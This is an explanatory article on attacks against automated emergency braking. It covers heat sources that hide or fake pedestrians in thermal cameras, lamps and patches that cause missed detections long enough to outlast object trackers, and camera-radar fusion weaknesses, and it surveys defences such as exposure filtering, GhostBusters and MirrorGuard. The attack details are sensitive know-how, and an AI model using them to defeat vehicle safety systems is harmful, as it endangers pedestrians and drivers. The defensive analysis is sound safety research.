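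Thermal cameras record the heat that objects emit, which makes pedestrians stand out in darkness and fog. Self-driving companies such as Zoox and Nuro have used them, and some suppliers offer them for driver assistance, but they are not part of typical production AEB. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that a heat source can hide a real pedestrian or leave a false one in the image. The source can be invisible to people, so a driver may not notice it.

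A pedestrian can disappear from a thermal camera's image when the camera compresses a wide range of temperatures into a limited number of grey levels. Suppose it spreads 256 levels evenly over a range of 20 °C. A pedestrian 5 °C warmer than the background differs from it by 64 levels. If a hot object widens the range to 200 °C, the difference shrinks to about 6 levels. Cameras normally adjust the spacing of the levels to preserve contrast, but a common method for doing this reverts to even spacing when the scene contains many different temperatures.

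Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested this with three thermal cameras on a car travelling at 40 km/h towards a pedestrian who stood beside a heat source. They ran three detectors on the recordings. The detectors missed the pedestrian in every image from the first camera, in 93% to 100% of images from the second, and in 43% to 78% from the third. In at least some of the tests, the researchers had adjusted the first camera to imitate a scene with very varied temperatures, so its 100% result reflects conditions that favour the attack.

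A thermal camera's calibration can make it show false pedestrians. The camera's pixels drift as they warm up or cool down, so it corrects them every few minutes while running. If a warm object stays in view during a correction, the camera can treat the object's heat as a pixel error and subtract it, which leaves a dark shape in later images even after the object has gone.

When the heat source was human-shaped, this left a figure that the detectors marked as a pedestrian. In drives at 40 km/h, they marked it in at least 92% of images from one camera, 84% from another and 55% from the third. The false figure could persist for minutes. The researchers also created human-shaped reflections inside a lens, but they tested that method in motion at only 2.5 km/h and very close to the heat source.

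The study measured detections but not braking. The difference matters for the calibration error because the false figure stays in the same part of the image while the car moves. Software that calculates closing speed from changes in the object's position would register a constant distance and might not brake. Software that assumes a pedestrian is standing on the road and uses the car's own speed could still trigger an emergency stop.

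Earlier researchers mostly tried to hide people from fixed infrared security cameras, often with warm or cold patches on their clothing. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?*, Aaryan and Zhou (2026) report that a board of small bulbs used in one such study reduced a pedestrian detector's average precision by 34.5% in recorded video. They consider attacks on thermal cameras directly relevant to night driving and warn that false obstacles could trigger emergency braking, but they list tests on actual automotive systems as an open problem.

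## When a perception error becomes a braking error

A detector that loses a pedestrian in half of its images has a serious fault, but the car may still stop in time. For interference with the camera to end in a crash, five things have to happen:

1. The light or other interference reaches the camera of a moving car.
2. The detector loses the obstacle or places it too far away.
3. The loss outlasts the object tracker and continues until it is too late to stop.
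4. No other sensor makes up for the loss.
5. The driver does not brake either.

The probability of a crash is the product of the probabilities of five steps, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. If every step were 80% likely, the probability of a crash would be only 33%. Multiplying success rates from separate experiments can be misleading, however, because the steps can share causes. For example, darkness makes a lamp more effective and also makes a pedestrian harder for the driver to see.

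### How much time the car can lose

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) towards a stationary obstacle, and its AEB triggers at a time to collision of 1.6 seconds. The trigger is an assumption for this example, since manufacturers choose their own. The car is then 22.2 metres from the obstacle. With a steady deceleration of 8 m/s², it needs 12.1 metres to stop, and with 5 m/s² it needs 19.3 metres. The distance left over gives the time the system can afford to lose:

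time to spare = time to collision at the trigger − speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

This comes to about 0.73 seconds with the stronger braking and 0.21 seconds with the weaker. The calculation ignores the time that brakes need to build up force, so the real margins are smaller. They also shrink as speed rises:

| Speed | Distance at the trigger | Time to spare at 8 m/s² | Time to spare at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
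| 30 km/h | 13.3 m | 1.08 s | 0.77 s |
| 50 km/h | 22.2 m | 0.73 s | 0.21 s |
| 70 km/h | 31.1 m | 0.38 s | none |

At 70 km/h with the weaker braking, the car hits the obstacle even if its perception is perfect.

AEB can still reduce the impact speed when a loss exceeds the margin. If the car at 50 km/h starts braking one second late at 8 m/s², it slows to about 28 km/h before impact. A loss that ends before the trigger point may do no harm, unless the software has to start measuring the obstacle again. The camera-only contest system needs about half a second for this, which would use up most of the 0.73-second margin.

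### Whether the light hides the obstacle when it matters

In the example, the attack has to hide the obstacle from the system by the time it is 22 metres away and, with strong braking, keep it hidden until it is 12 metres away. Some attacks have worked on moving cars, but the laser and printed patch that Liu and colleagues tested hid a stop sign, which AEB does not treat as an obstacle. Domeke and colleagues tested FLASH only on a parked car.

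Emergency lights and low sun meet the first condition more easily because nobody has to keep a beam aimed at the lens, but they give an attacker much less control over what the detector misses. Attacks with the most precise effects are generally the hardest to maintain on a moving car.

A high average success rate can also hide an attack's failures at the distances that matter. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested published patterns that hide stop signs from detectors. They filmed the printed signs from 45 metres down to 4 and measured how often each detector missed them. They then removed detections at the same rates in the SVL driving simulator, where the car used a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo system and openpilot's speed control.

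The patterns hid the sign from the detectors in up to 71.2% of images overall, but the car never ran the sign in tests at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs for each combination of speed, pattern and detector. Most of the missed detections occurred far away, where the sign was small and the detectors often missed even an unaltered one. At 15 to 20 metres, one detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of images, and the car needed only about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph.

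This objection is weaker against an attacker who knows about it. When the researchers redesigned the patterns for the distances that affect braking, the share of runs in which the car failed to stop rose by about 70 percentage points on average.

Another test used a patterned T-shirt that hides a pedestrian from the detector. The car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with a redesigned one. At 25 mph the original pattern caused no collisions for two of the three detectors, but at 35 mph it caused collisions in 60% to 100% of runs. A faster car has to detect the pedestrian from farther away, where the pedestrian is easier to hide. These tests used printed patterns and a single camera, so they show how detection failures lead to collisions but not how well a lamp would work.

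### Whether the loss outlasts the tracker

An object tracker normally keeps an obstacle for a set number of images after the detector loses it. Wang and colleagues compared settings that delete an object after 5, 6 or 40 missed images, which is 0.25, 0.3 or 2 seconds at 20 images a second. The longest setting would keep the obstacle for the whole 1.6 seconds in the example if the predicted position stayed accurate.

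Whether the misses occur together matters as much as how many there are. If a detector misses an obstacle in 70% of images and each miss is independent, the probability of missing it in *n* images in a row is:

probability = 0.7ⁿ

The chance of missing the obstacle in every image is about 12% for six images and less than one in a million for 40. Wang and colleagues removed detections at random, which makes long runs of misses unlikely. A flashing lamp can hide the obstacle during the same part of every cycle, so its misses come in groups. Their simulation may therefore understate the effect of a lamp that causes the same average number of misses.

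An attacker can also target the tracker by shifting an obstacle's bounding box instead of removing it. This can make the tracker calculate a false movement, so the correct box no longer fits the predicted position when it returns. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* reports that this took two or three images on average, whereas hiding an object works reliably only if the object stays hidden until the tracker deletes it. A later attack in *ControlLoc* (2024) succeeded in 98.1% of cases and needed 2.8 images on average.

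Both attacks require control over where the box appears, which an attacker can't get with a plain lamp. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) and its successor also count an attack as successful when it breaks the link between the obstacle and its track, whether or not a collision follows. Once the interference stops, a tracker that needs three or four detections to start a new track could recover the obstacle in about 0.2 seconds at 20 images a second. That delay is nearly all of the spare time with weak braking, but less than a third of the spare time with strong braking.

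Production systems may retain more past detections than research software does. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published sign-hiding attacks on four production car models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, a success rate of 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers. One likely reason is that the cars stored a detected sign and its location until they had passed it, so a hiding attack failed if the car detected the sign even once on the approach. AEB cannot rely on the same kind of memory for a pedestrian, who may move. The result is still a reason not to apply laboratory success rates directly to production cars.

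*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* describes a closed-loop test of what happens when the tracker loses an obstacle. The test used an unnamed driving simulator, a lidar-based detector and an AEB that triggered at a time to collision of 1.2 seconds. In 720 runs without perception errors, the car had no collisions in the highway scenario. When the tracker lost the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds, the car crashed in 27.3% of highway runs. In stop-and-go traffic, crashes were less common, but the gap fell below one metre in 34.6% of runs, up from 2.3%.

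In the 50 km/h example, the car could make up for the average braking delay of 0.6 seconds with strong braking but not with weak braking. Smaller errors also affected braking. When the software overestimated the distance by 20%, highway braking started half a second late on average. When detections came and went between images, the car repeatedly braked and released the brakes in 52.4% of runs.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because emergency braking occurred in 6.1% of the error-free runs, even though the lowest time to collision in those runs was 1.6 seconds and the stated trigger was 1.2 seconds. The researchers also inserted the errors directly into the detector's output, so the test does not measure how often a physical attack would produce them.

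### Whether another sensor prevents the crash

AEB can still brake if it has a data source that the interference does not affect. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested this in 360 closed-loop runs with openpilot 0.9.7 and the MetaDrive simulator. In 120 of the runs, they made the vehicle ahead seem 10 to 38 metres farther away than it was. The others involved steering errors, alone or combined with distance errors.

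Without any safety system, all 120 distance-error runs ended in an accident. AEB alone prevented every accident when it received correct data from an independent source, but only 23 (19.17%) when it used the same corrupted distance as the cruise control.

Zhou and colleagues found a smaller benefit in the CARLA simulator, with 1,000 runs for each attack method. Their malicious software altered the camera images that openpilot 0.8.9 used for adaptive cruise control, making the car accelerate towards the vehicle ahead. Every run ended in a collision when there were no safety interventions. The researchers then added a simulated driver, limits on acceleration and AEB:

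| AEB in the cruise control test | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|
| Switched off | 82.6% |
| On, using the same corrupted camera | 82.6% |
| On, using a separate, unaffected camera | 48.7% |

AEB made no difference when it relied on the same corrupted camera. Even with correct images, it often braked too late because the car had gradually sped up and closed the gap.

The perfect result in the MetaDrive tests probably overstates what a production car would achieve. Under its formula, the AEB in those tests applies 90% braking at 50 mph once the time to collision falls below 5.9 seconds, far earlier than in the example above. The independent data were also free of errors, unlike data from a real sensor. Without any attack, openpilot crashed in 10 of 20 runs when the vehicle ahead suddenly stopped, so AEB may have prevented some accidents that the attack did not cause.

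#### Separate sensors in one calculation

Although bright light does not affect radar, it can still distort the braking decision if the software combines the radar and camera measurements first. Suppose the obstacle in the 50 km/h example is 20 metres away. The radar measures this correctly, but the camera reports 35 metres. If the software gives the radar 70% of the weight and the camera 30%, it calculates:

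combined distance = 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 35 = 24.5 metres

The true time to collision is 1.44 seconds, which should already have triggered the brakes. The system calculates 1.76 seconds, so the car does not brake yet. If the camera error stays at 15 metres, braking starts about 0.32 seconds late. The car can still stop in time if it decelerates at 8 m/s², but not at 5 m/s².

Many systems combine measurements with a Kalman filter, which predicts an object's next position and speed and corrects the prediction with new sensor data. In *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems*, Ma, Sharp and colleagues (2020) altered the camera measurements fed to such a filter but not the radar data. They recorded two driving scenes in the CARLA simulator and calculated how a driver would respond to the resulting forward collision warnings.

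In the first scene, the car was closing on a slower vehicle at 10 metres per second, and the driver needed 12.76 metres to avoid a collision. Without the attack, and with an assumed reaction time of 1.2 seconds, the driver began braking 14.57 metres away. The attack delayed the warning by half a second, so the driver began braking 9.58 metres away, which was too late.

The warning failed here, not AEB. The assumed driver braked at only about 3.9 m/s², whereas a working AEB braking at 8 m/s² could remove the same closing speed in 6.3 metres and still prevent the crash. The attack also required detailed knowledge of the filter and large, carefully planned changes to the data. Nobody has shown that a lamp can produce those changes.

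Neural networks that combine sensors can depend even more heavily on the camera. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five such networks on recorded drives. They corrupted the front camera images or the radar data, never both. The table shows mean average precision, a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 1, for the two networks that detect objects. The researchers used different baselines for the camera and radar tests.

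| Corruption | RADIANT, before and after | CRN, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest Gaussian blur of the front camera | 0.363 → 0.272 | 0.473 → 0.353 |
| 70% of radar points removed | 0.380 → 0.370 | 0.575 → 0.559 |
| False radar points added, equal to 50% of the originals | 0.380 → 0.372 | 0.575 → 0.537 |

Blurring the camera image reduced accuracy by about a quarter, even though the radar data were intact, while removing most of the radar data barely changed it. The researchers explain that networks that combine camera and radar data commonly propose objects from the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match those objects. If the camera misses an object, a correct radar echo from it may therefore have little effect.

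The researchers tested blur and lens distortion, not glare or flashing light, and they did not measure braking. The networks were also research models, so a production AEB system may give radar more influence. But the results contradict the assumption that adding radar automatically protects a car against camera errors.

#### Stationary obstacles

Radar measures closing speed particularly well, which makes moving vehicles stand out, but a parked car is harder to separate from its surroundings. From a car travelling at 50 km/h on a straight road, a parked car ahead, a bridge and a metal cover in the road all appear to approach at nearly 50 km/h. If the radar cannot measure their height and position precisely, it may be unclear which of them is in the way.

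Designers can reduce false braking by giving stationary echoes less weight or by requiring the camera to confirm them. Either choice makes the radar less useful when the camera fails. This may answer the question Feldman and colleagues raised about the radar in the Tesla crashes. The closed-loop tests of independent AEB described above mostly involved a moving vehicle ahead, so they provide little evidence about the harder case of a stationary one.

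#### Which sensor prevails

When the sensors disagree, the decision rule can matter more than the number of sensors. Suppose interference makes the camera miss an obstacle 90% of the time, while the radar misses it 5% of the time, and the errors are independent. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the system misses the obstacle 4.5% of the time. If both have to detect it, the system misses it 90.5% of the time.

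The golf cart built by Akula and colleagues follows the stricter rule, braking only when both sensors detect an obstacle. If either sensor could trigger the brakes, a camera failure would not prevent braking, but a projected pedestrian or a false radar echo could cause false braking on its own.

#### A production AEB that did not fire

An AEB that the attack doesn't affect may also fail to brake because its trigger is too conservative. In one road test, researchers installed openpilot on a 2019 Toyota Camry, which kept its own forward collision warning and AEB. They altered openpilot's lane data in software to reproduce the effect of a deceptive pattern on the road. At about 45 km/h, the car steered out of its lane and hit cardboard boxes in all ten trials, compared with none of the ten trials without the attack.

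The Camry's AEB never activated. Its collision warning sounded in five trials, an average of 0.46 seconds before impact. After checking the owner's manual, the researchers suggested that Toyota's AEB brakes only when a collision is extremely likely, a policy that reduces false braking.

The test shows that a car with separate, working AEB can still crash when another driver assistance function makes an error. It does not show that the attack deceived the AEB, because the attack changed only openpilot's lane data. Also, five of the ten collisions were side impacts, which AEB does not normally prevent, and the AEB software may not treat cardboard boxes as vehicles or people.

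### Whether the driver brakes

AEB is a backup for the driver, so missed braking causes a crash only if the driver also fails to avoid the obstacle. An attentive driver may see a pedestrian that the camera has missed. But a driver who relies on the forward collision warning may not get one, because the same perception error can suppress it.

A correct warning can still come too late for the driver to react. Zhou and colleagues tested their attack on a Lexus NX running openpilot, against a full-size model car. With the attack active and AEB on, the Lexus hit the model. The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before impact, less than the 2.5-second average reaction time the researchers assumed. The model had a frame of plastic pipe, which reflects radar much less than a metal car does, so the collision is weak evidence about how a radar-equipped AEB would respond to a real vehicle.

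In the MetaDrive tests, a simulated driver with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds prevented 40% of the accidents caused by false distances, compared with 53% to 55% for reaction times between 1 and 2 seconds. The simulated driver responded to signs such as warnings, unexpected acceleration and a gap of less than one vehicle length. A real driver watching the road would probably react to a stopped car well before the gap became that small, while a distracted driver might not react at all.

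Chen and colleagues also warn that AEB can interfere with a driver's response. When they combined distance and steering errors, the driver alone prevented 69.17% of accidents, but the driver together with AEB and a check on control commands prevented only 50% to 51.67%. They attribute the drop mainly to AEB overriding the driver. That explanation is doubtful because, by their own figures, the driver and the command check prevented only 38.33% without AEB, so adding AEB improved the result.

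### When the car brakes for nothing

Fewer things have to go wrong for false braking than for a crash caused by missed braking, and false braking can happen even when the driver is attentive. Whether it causes harm depends on how long the car brakes and how closely another vehicle is following.

In the lidar simulations, a false obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs. In 72.6% of these cases, the obstacle lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Deceleration exceeded 6.5 m/s² in 29.4% of the false braking events. The simulated car did not collide with anything, but in 38.7% of the affected runs, the time gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds immediately afterwards.

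*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) compares false and missed braking in a closed-loop test in CARLA. The simulated cars shared their sensor data, and one of them sent false positions to another. The test shows how position errors affect driving, though it did not involve a physical attack on a sensor. When the false data made a vehicle in the next lane appear to be in the car's path, the car braked unnecessarily on 9 of 12 clear roads. When the data made a stopped vehicle in the car's path appear to be outside it, the car braked late in 4 of 10 cases, with the time to collision falling from 2.6 seconds to below 1.5. The samples are small, and adaptive cruise control did the braking, not AEB.

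A system that keeps braking after the false obstacle disappears creates a much greater risk than one that quickly releases the brakes. If a car brakes at 8 m/s² for 0.3 seconds, it loses about 9 km/h, and a following car whose driver takes 1.2 seconds to react gets about 2.5 metres closer before the driver reacts. If the first car instead brakes to a stop from 50 km/h and the second can brake equally hard, the second needs a gap of almost 17 metres to avoid a collision, or about 35 metres if its driver takes 2.5 seconds to react.

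In the second scene tested by Ma and colleagues, a false collision warning made the driver brake for two seconds. The car behind, which had been following at a distance of 7 metres, closed by 7.84 metres and hit the braking car. The example shows that false braking can cause a crash, but the conditions were unusually dangerous. At 27 metres per second, a 7-metre gap is about a quarter of a second, and the researchers assumed that the following driver was distracted throughout.

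Braking for a real obstacle can also lead to a rear-end collision. In the driving contest, Hiratsuka and colleagues compared the same simulated scenes with and without AEB. Of 35 scenes in which the car had caused a collision without AEB, 9 still ended that way with it, while 11 ended with another vehicle hitting the car from behind. False braking exposes the people in both vehicles to the same risk when there is no real collision to avoid.

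## Defences and what they cost

Engineers can counter interference at any point between the lens and the brakes. A filter can keep unwanted light off the camera chip, and software can discard a bad exposure, clean up an image or compare one sensor with another. These measures can also make braking worse. If a defence removes part of a real obstacle from the image or takes too long, the car may brake late, and if it makes the software accept weaker evidence, the car may brake when there is no obstacle. At 50 km/h, the car travels another 1.4 metres for each tenth of a second of delay.

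### Optics and sensor design

Petit and colleagues proposed hardware and software countermeasures in 2015. One of the simplest hardware defences is the infrared-cut filter described earlier. It adds no delay, but it doesn't block visible light, and some vehicle cameras lack one because it costs money or weakens their night vision. A narrower filter can block one laser colour but lets others through, and a filter for red or green light would also dim traffic lights.

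A lens hood shades the lens from light outside the camera's view, such as high sun. It can't block a lamp beside a pedestrian on the road ahead, because the light from both arrives from almost the same direction.

Coatings reduce the flare that forms when light bounces between two glass surfaces inside the lens. Plain glass reflects about 4% of the light at each surface, so two reflections leave 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%, of a lamp's light. A coating that cuts each reflection to 0.5% leaves 0.0025%, or 1/64 as much. But the brightest light in a road scene can be more than a million times as bright as the darkest detail, so even this can show up in the image. Feldman and colleagues note that no lens is entirely immune to flare, even with modern coatings. Coatings also don't prevent scattering from scratches or a dirty windscreen, or saturation where the lamp appears in the image.

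A second camera helps most against a narrow laser beam, which may hit only one lens. It helps less against a lamp or low sun, which can dazzle both cameras at once, especially if they sit side by side behind the windscreen. Different exposure settings would make both cameras less likely to fail together, because the one with the shorter exposure saturates only in brighter light. The second camera adds cost, and the software needs a rule for when the cameras give conflicting results.

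Changing the chip can remove some weaknesses. A global shutter prevents rolling-shutter stripes, and a chip that captures bright and dark detail at the same moment avoids the conflict between exposures that FLASH exploits. Domeke and colleagues do not expect FLASH to transfer directly to such chips, although they did not test any. These chips can still produce stripes if they read the image row by row. Neither feature helps against a steady light that exceeds the chip's dynamic range, or protects cars that already have older cameras.

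### Rejecting inconsistent exposures

A camera that takes its exposures one after another could check them before merging them. Domeke and colleagues built a filter that measures the brightness of the short, medium and long exposures and compares each with its normal or recent value. If one differs too much, the filter leaves it out or gives it almost no weight, so the detector still gets an image, built entirely or almost entirely from the other two.

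The researchers tested the filter in their own software on simulated night scenes, not inside a commercial camera. They corrupted only the long exposure. The filter identified the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and rejected no clean exposures. The median brightness error fell from 60.46% to 12.60%.

The improvement in brightness doesn't measure the detail the camera loses when it rejects an exposure. The commercial chip mentioned earlier uses exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. If a dark coat produces 2 electrons per millisecond, the long exposure records 100 electrons and the medium one 12.5. With a noise floor of 3 electrons, rejecting the long exposure reduces the coat's signal from about 33 times the noise to about 4 times, so the coat may still be visible, but much less clearly.

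The prototype added a median delay of 109 milliseconds for each set of exposures. A camera that records 30 images a second delivers a new set every 33 milliseconds, so the prototype could not process the sets as fast as they arrived. But it was unoptimised Python code, and a version built into the camera's processor might run much faster.

Domeke and colleagues did not test corruption of the short or medium exposure, or of several exposures at once. They also warn that sudden harmless changes in light can make exposures inconsistent. A car passing under a street lamp might therefore trigger the filter. A needless rejection would make one image noisier, which is much less serious than needless braking.

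The researchers suggest two other measures, which they did not test. One is to vary the timing of the exposures slightly at random, so that regular pulses do not keep hitting the same part of the sequence. In the commercial chip, the long exposure takes up nearly 90% of the total exposure time, so most flashes would still fall within it. But the damage might vary more from image to image, which would make it easier for an object tracker to keep following objects through the damaged images. Random timing could also disrupt other systems that rely on a steady frame rate. The second is to light the scene with the camera's own lamp, which only some cameras have.

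### Flare removal and retraining

Software can try to remove flare from the image before the detector runs. Feldman and colleagues tested four existing flare-removal methods on videos of emergency vehicles. The table shows how long each took on an RTX 3090 graphics card and the detectors' average confidence afterwards.

| Flare removal | Time per image | Faster R-CNN confidence | YOLOv3 confidence |
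|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| HTNN | 19 ms | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Flare7K | 70 ms | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Flare7K++ | 70 ms | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| ILFR | 167 ms | 0.44 | 0.50 |

None of the methods raised Faster R-CNN's confidence, and the only gain for YOLOv3 was 0.01. Three of the four also took longer than the 33 milliseconds available for each image at 30 images a second, even before the detector started. The methods were designed mainly to make pictures look better to people, and a picture that looks cleaner can still lack the detail a detector needs.

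Feldman and colleagues therefore developed their own defence, Caracetamol, which processes each image in four steps:

1. A neural network called a denoiser removes the flare from emergency lights.
2. A copy of the car's detector, retrained on night scenes with artificial emergency lights, searches the cleaned image.
3. The car's original detector searches the unaltered image.
4. The software combines the results of both detectors.

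The third step keeps everything the original detector would have found, in case the denoiser erases a real object. The next table shows the separate effects of the denoiser and the retraining on average confidence.

| Detector | Original | Denoiser only | Retraining only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

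The denoiser did not help any of the original detectors. Retraining accounted for almost all of the gain for Faster R-CNN, while YOLOv3 needed both retraining and the denoiser. With both measures, the share of scores above 0.5 rose from 51% to 100% for YOLOv3 and from 71% to 95% for Faster R-CNN, but only from 47% to 56% for SSD. A carmaker would have to test the defence on its own detector, because a gain for one design does not reliably predict a gain for another.

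The denoiser takes only about 5 milliseconds per image. Together with the retrained YOLOv3, it processed 38 images a second on the RTX 3090 and 50 on an RTX 6000. With Faster R-CNN, the rates were 27 and 33. These figures exclude the original detector in the third step. If the RTX 3090 ran both YOLOv3 detectors one after the other, it would take about 47 milliseconds per image, which is 21 images a second. Running them side by side would avoid the delay but take more computing power.

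The confidence figures also leave out the third and fourth steps. Keeping the detections from both detectors protects against missed obstacles, but it can keep the false detections from both too. Feldman and colleagues did not count these, so the effect on false braking is unknown. The denoiser was trained on about 1,000 images from the same YouTube collection as the test videos, so it may work less well on unfamiliar cameras and lamps.

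Caracetamol's main practical advantage is that it is software-only, so a manufacturer could in principle add it to existing single-camera cars. It cannot restore an obstacle that saturation has erased from the image, and its training covered emergency lights but not reflective clothing.

### Checking objects against the scene

Cleaner images do not help against a projected pedestrian, because the projection may already be perfectly clear. Nassi and colleagues developed a check called GhostBusters, which examines an object after the detector has found it. Four small neural networks each look at one clue:

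- **Context:** whether the surroundings are a likely place for such an object
- **Surface:** whether bricks, leaves or another texture show through it
- **Light:** whether its brightness is unusual
- **Depth:** whether parts of the scene shift differently as the car moves, as they do when some are closer than others

A final network combines the four results. On a test set of 5,108 images, GhostBusters recognised 99.4% of projected road signs without rejecting a real one. A single network trained for the same task recognised 97.6%. When the researchers added GhostBusters to seven sign detectors, the share of projections that fooled them fell from about 90% to below 1% on average. The check took 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a graphics card.

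The researchers trained and tested it on road signs, so these figures do not apply directly to AEB. The depth clue might work better for pedestrians, because a real sign is as flat as a picture of one, but a real person is not. The context clue would probably be weaker, because a pedestrian can appear almost anywhere on a road.

Errors would also matter more, because rejecting a real pedestrian could prevent the car from braking, whereas rejecting a real speed-limit sign is only a nuisance. A check that can block emergency braking needs a much larger test, because even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, the result would still be compatible with one wrong rejection in about 1,700.

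#### Stereo depth

When a striped van appears at the wrong distance, the software has to detect the error without discarding the van. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective against their repeating patterns. They propose finding and suppressing false depth with similarity scores, which measure how well patches from the left and right images match.

The software can flag a distance as unreliable when several matches have nearly equal scores, as with the striped van in the earlier example, but ordinary fences and striped lorries may trigger the same warning. The software then needs another way to measure the distance, because choosing the nearest match would lead to false braking and choosing the farthest could delay braking for a real obstacle.

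*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) suggests using lidar as a reference for correcting stereo errors. This could provide a direct check on the stereo depth estimate, but only in cars that have lidar.

#### Mirrors and lidar

Bouferroum and colleagues developed MirrorGuard to counter false obstacles created by mirrors. It removes points from the lidar data before any detector uses them. It looks for large flat surfaces that could be mirrors, then applies three physical tests. The line from the lidar to a false point must pass through the mirror. The point must appear to lie behind the mirror, where an opaque board would block a direct view. It should also look unusually dark, because the mirror weakens the light on the way out and again on the way back.

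In nine recordings of real mirror attacks, MirrorGuard removed 96.31% of the false vehicle's points, and 98.30% of the points it removed were false. Of 22.9 million other points, it wrongly removed 483. In the driving simulations described earlier, the car with MirrorGuard made no false stops in 20 attack runs and had no rear-end collisions in five more runs with a car behind it.

The filter needs at least four scans of a suspicious object, which are harder to get as the car goes faster. At 35 km/h, it missed the false vehicle in two of ten simulated runs because the vehicle appeared in only three scans. That may also be too brief to cause braking, since the car's object tracker reported the false vehicle at most once in those two runs.

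MirrorGuard processes a scan in 59 milliseconds on average, but it holds back points near a suspected mirror until it has enough evidence. These points reach the driving software 0.73 seconds after the scan, compared with 0.13 seconds for all others. They make up about 5% of a scan, but some could come from a real pedestrian. A car at 30 km/h travels 6.1 metres in 0.73 seconds. With a much shorter wait, MirrorGuard would still have removed 94.92% of the false points in the real recordings. For emergency braking, the faster response may be worth the small loss of accuracy.

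Bouferroum and colleagues also trained five machine-learning detectors to find the false points. The best two did about as well as MirrorGuard when their training data included the mirror angle being tested. At angles outside their training range, these two found on average only 50.0% and 60.9% of the false points. MirrorGuard uses the geometry of reflection, so it does not need examples of each angle. However, it detects only flat, stationary mirrors that add false obstacles, not those that hide real ones. Two earlier defences against injected laser pulses missed every false vehicle in the recordings, so a defence against one kind of lidar attack may not work against another.

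### Confirming radar detections with the camera

A car with radar can check whether the radar and camera agree. On the golf cart that Akula and colleagues built, the camera software counts edges only in the area where the radar has found an object. At 25 metres, that area is 1.3% of the picture. The check takes 0.12 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop and needs no training data.

This design should resist a projected pedestrian, because the radar cannot detect a flat picture on the road. It offers less protection against a false radar echo. At the chosen threshold, the camera check wrongly confirmed an obstacle in about half of the image areas that had none, so a similar share of false echoes might pass if they coincided with similar scenery.

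That low threshold caused false braking in all three staged sessions where the object stood outside the cart's path. But in ordinary driving, the cart braked in 29 of 33 sessions, and the researchers reviewed the braking and found a real obstacle in the cart's path each time.

The researchers did not test any attacks. Bright light would probably be a serious problem because a fully saturated area of the image is uniformly white and has no edges, so the software would discard a correct radar detection. The same can happen with a plain surface in normal light. In one example, the software rejected a corrugated metal sheet 10.7 metres away because only 0.3% of its pixels were edges.

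### Responding to a blinded camera

The system first has to detect that the camera is unreliable. Domeke and colleagues point out that a car may keep relying on a corrupted camera if the images arrive in the correct format and no fault appears. A dirty lens can cause the same problem, because a camera with a blurred view can still deliver technically valid images. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* used blur to imitate dust on the lens in its camera-radar tests. Software can check for large saturated areas or a sudden loss of contrast, but these checks may miss fine stripes.

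Once the system has detected the problem, it can warn the driver, slow the car, rely on radar or switch AEB off.

A warning, which US rules already require for some faults, is the least intrusive response. It works best when the interference lasts, as with low sun. A driver who takes 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to react travels 17 to 35 metres in that time at 50 km/h. FLASH lost most of its effect beyond about ten metres in simulation, so a warning triggered by a similar lamp would come too late for an obstacle beside the lamp. Drivers who get frequent warnings on sunny evenings could also learn to ignore them.

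Slowing down gives the driver and the system more time. A car braking at 8 m/s² stops in 4.3 metres from 30 km/h, compared with 12.1 metres from 50 km/h. But slowing gently from 50 to 30 km/h at 2 m/s² takes 2.8 seconds and 31 metres, so this defence also helps mainly against lasting interference. It would let anyone with a suitable lamp slow traffic, and unexpected slowing can endanger the cars behind. Automatic slowing makes more sense when cruise control is already setting the speed than when the driver is pressing the accelerator.

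Relying on radar keeps some emergency braking available, and an independent source of data prevented many crashes in the simulations described earlier. But the software would have to let the radar trigger the brakes without confirmation from the camera. That increases the risk of false braking for bridges and metal covers, and an attacker could blind the camera to make a false radar echo more effective. Designers can limit this risk by requiring a stronger or longer-lasting radar signal while the camera is blind, although this delays braking.

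Switching AEB off prevents false braking caused by bad data, but it removes protection when glare may be dazzling the driver too. It also lets an attacker disable the system just by triggering the fault detector. For a car with radar, warning the driver and keeping a cautious form of radar braking therefore seems better than switching AEB off completely. A car with only one camera doesn't have this fallback, so it depends more on an early warning and a lower speed.

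### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that stops a known attack may fail against a modified version. The attacker can buy the same car, study its software and try many variations in private. If a defence stops 95% of possible patterns and an attacker tries 20 with independent results, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A defence's average success rate against old attacks is therefore little help in predicting how it would perform against the best attack someone could find. Researchers need to test each defence against attackers who know exactly how it works and adapt their attacks to it.

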